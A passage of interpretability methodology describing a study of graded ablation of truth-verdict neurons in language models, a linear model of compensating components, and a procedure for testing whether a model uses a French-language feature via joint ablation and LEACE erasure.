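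Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups wait until something fails. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models, where one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they moved them step by step from their value on a statement towards their value on its opposite. If λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, then the contribution of a later component to the right verdict is approximately

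E(λ) = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants for each component. When γ is negative, the component pushes against the core neurons, and it pushes less when their signal weakens. Deletion then looks like a repair, although the component has only stopped opposing. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others to within about 9% of each component's range. They selected the components for their links to words about truth, however, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

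This account also shows why setting a neuron to zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. On the true statement, setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −3, far past the opposite value. On the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 3, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. SAE features that are usually off have less of this problem, because zero is a normal value for them.

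### Testing whether a model uses a feature

To test whether a model uses a French feature, a researcher can first change the feature gradually within its natural range and measure the model's error on French text and on other text. If the error doesn't change, the researcher can look for other features that carry French, delete them together with the first, and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. Deleting the same number of equally active features unrelated to French shows how much damage any such deletion would cause.

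A null result from this test is inconclusive if the researcher missed a copy. To rule that out, the researcher can erase French from the whole activation vector, for instance with LEACE, and confirm on new texts that a newly trained probe does no better than chance. If the model still handles French as well as before, it probably doesn't rely on linearly readable information about French at that layer and those tokens. It could still use a nonlinear trace of the language, or later layers could infer the language again from tokens the researcher left unchanged.
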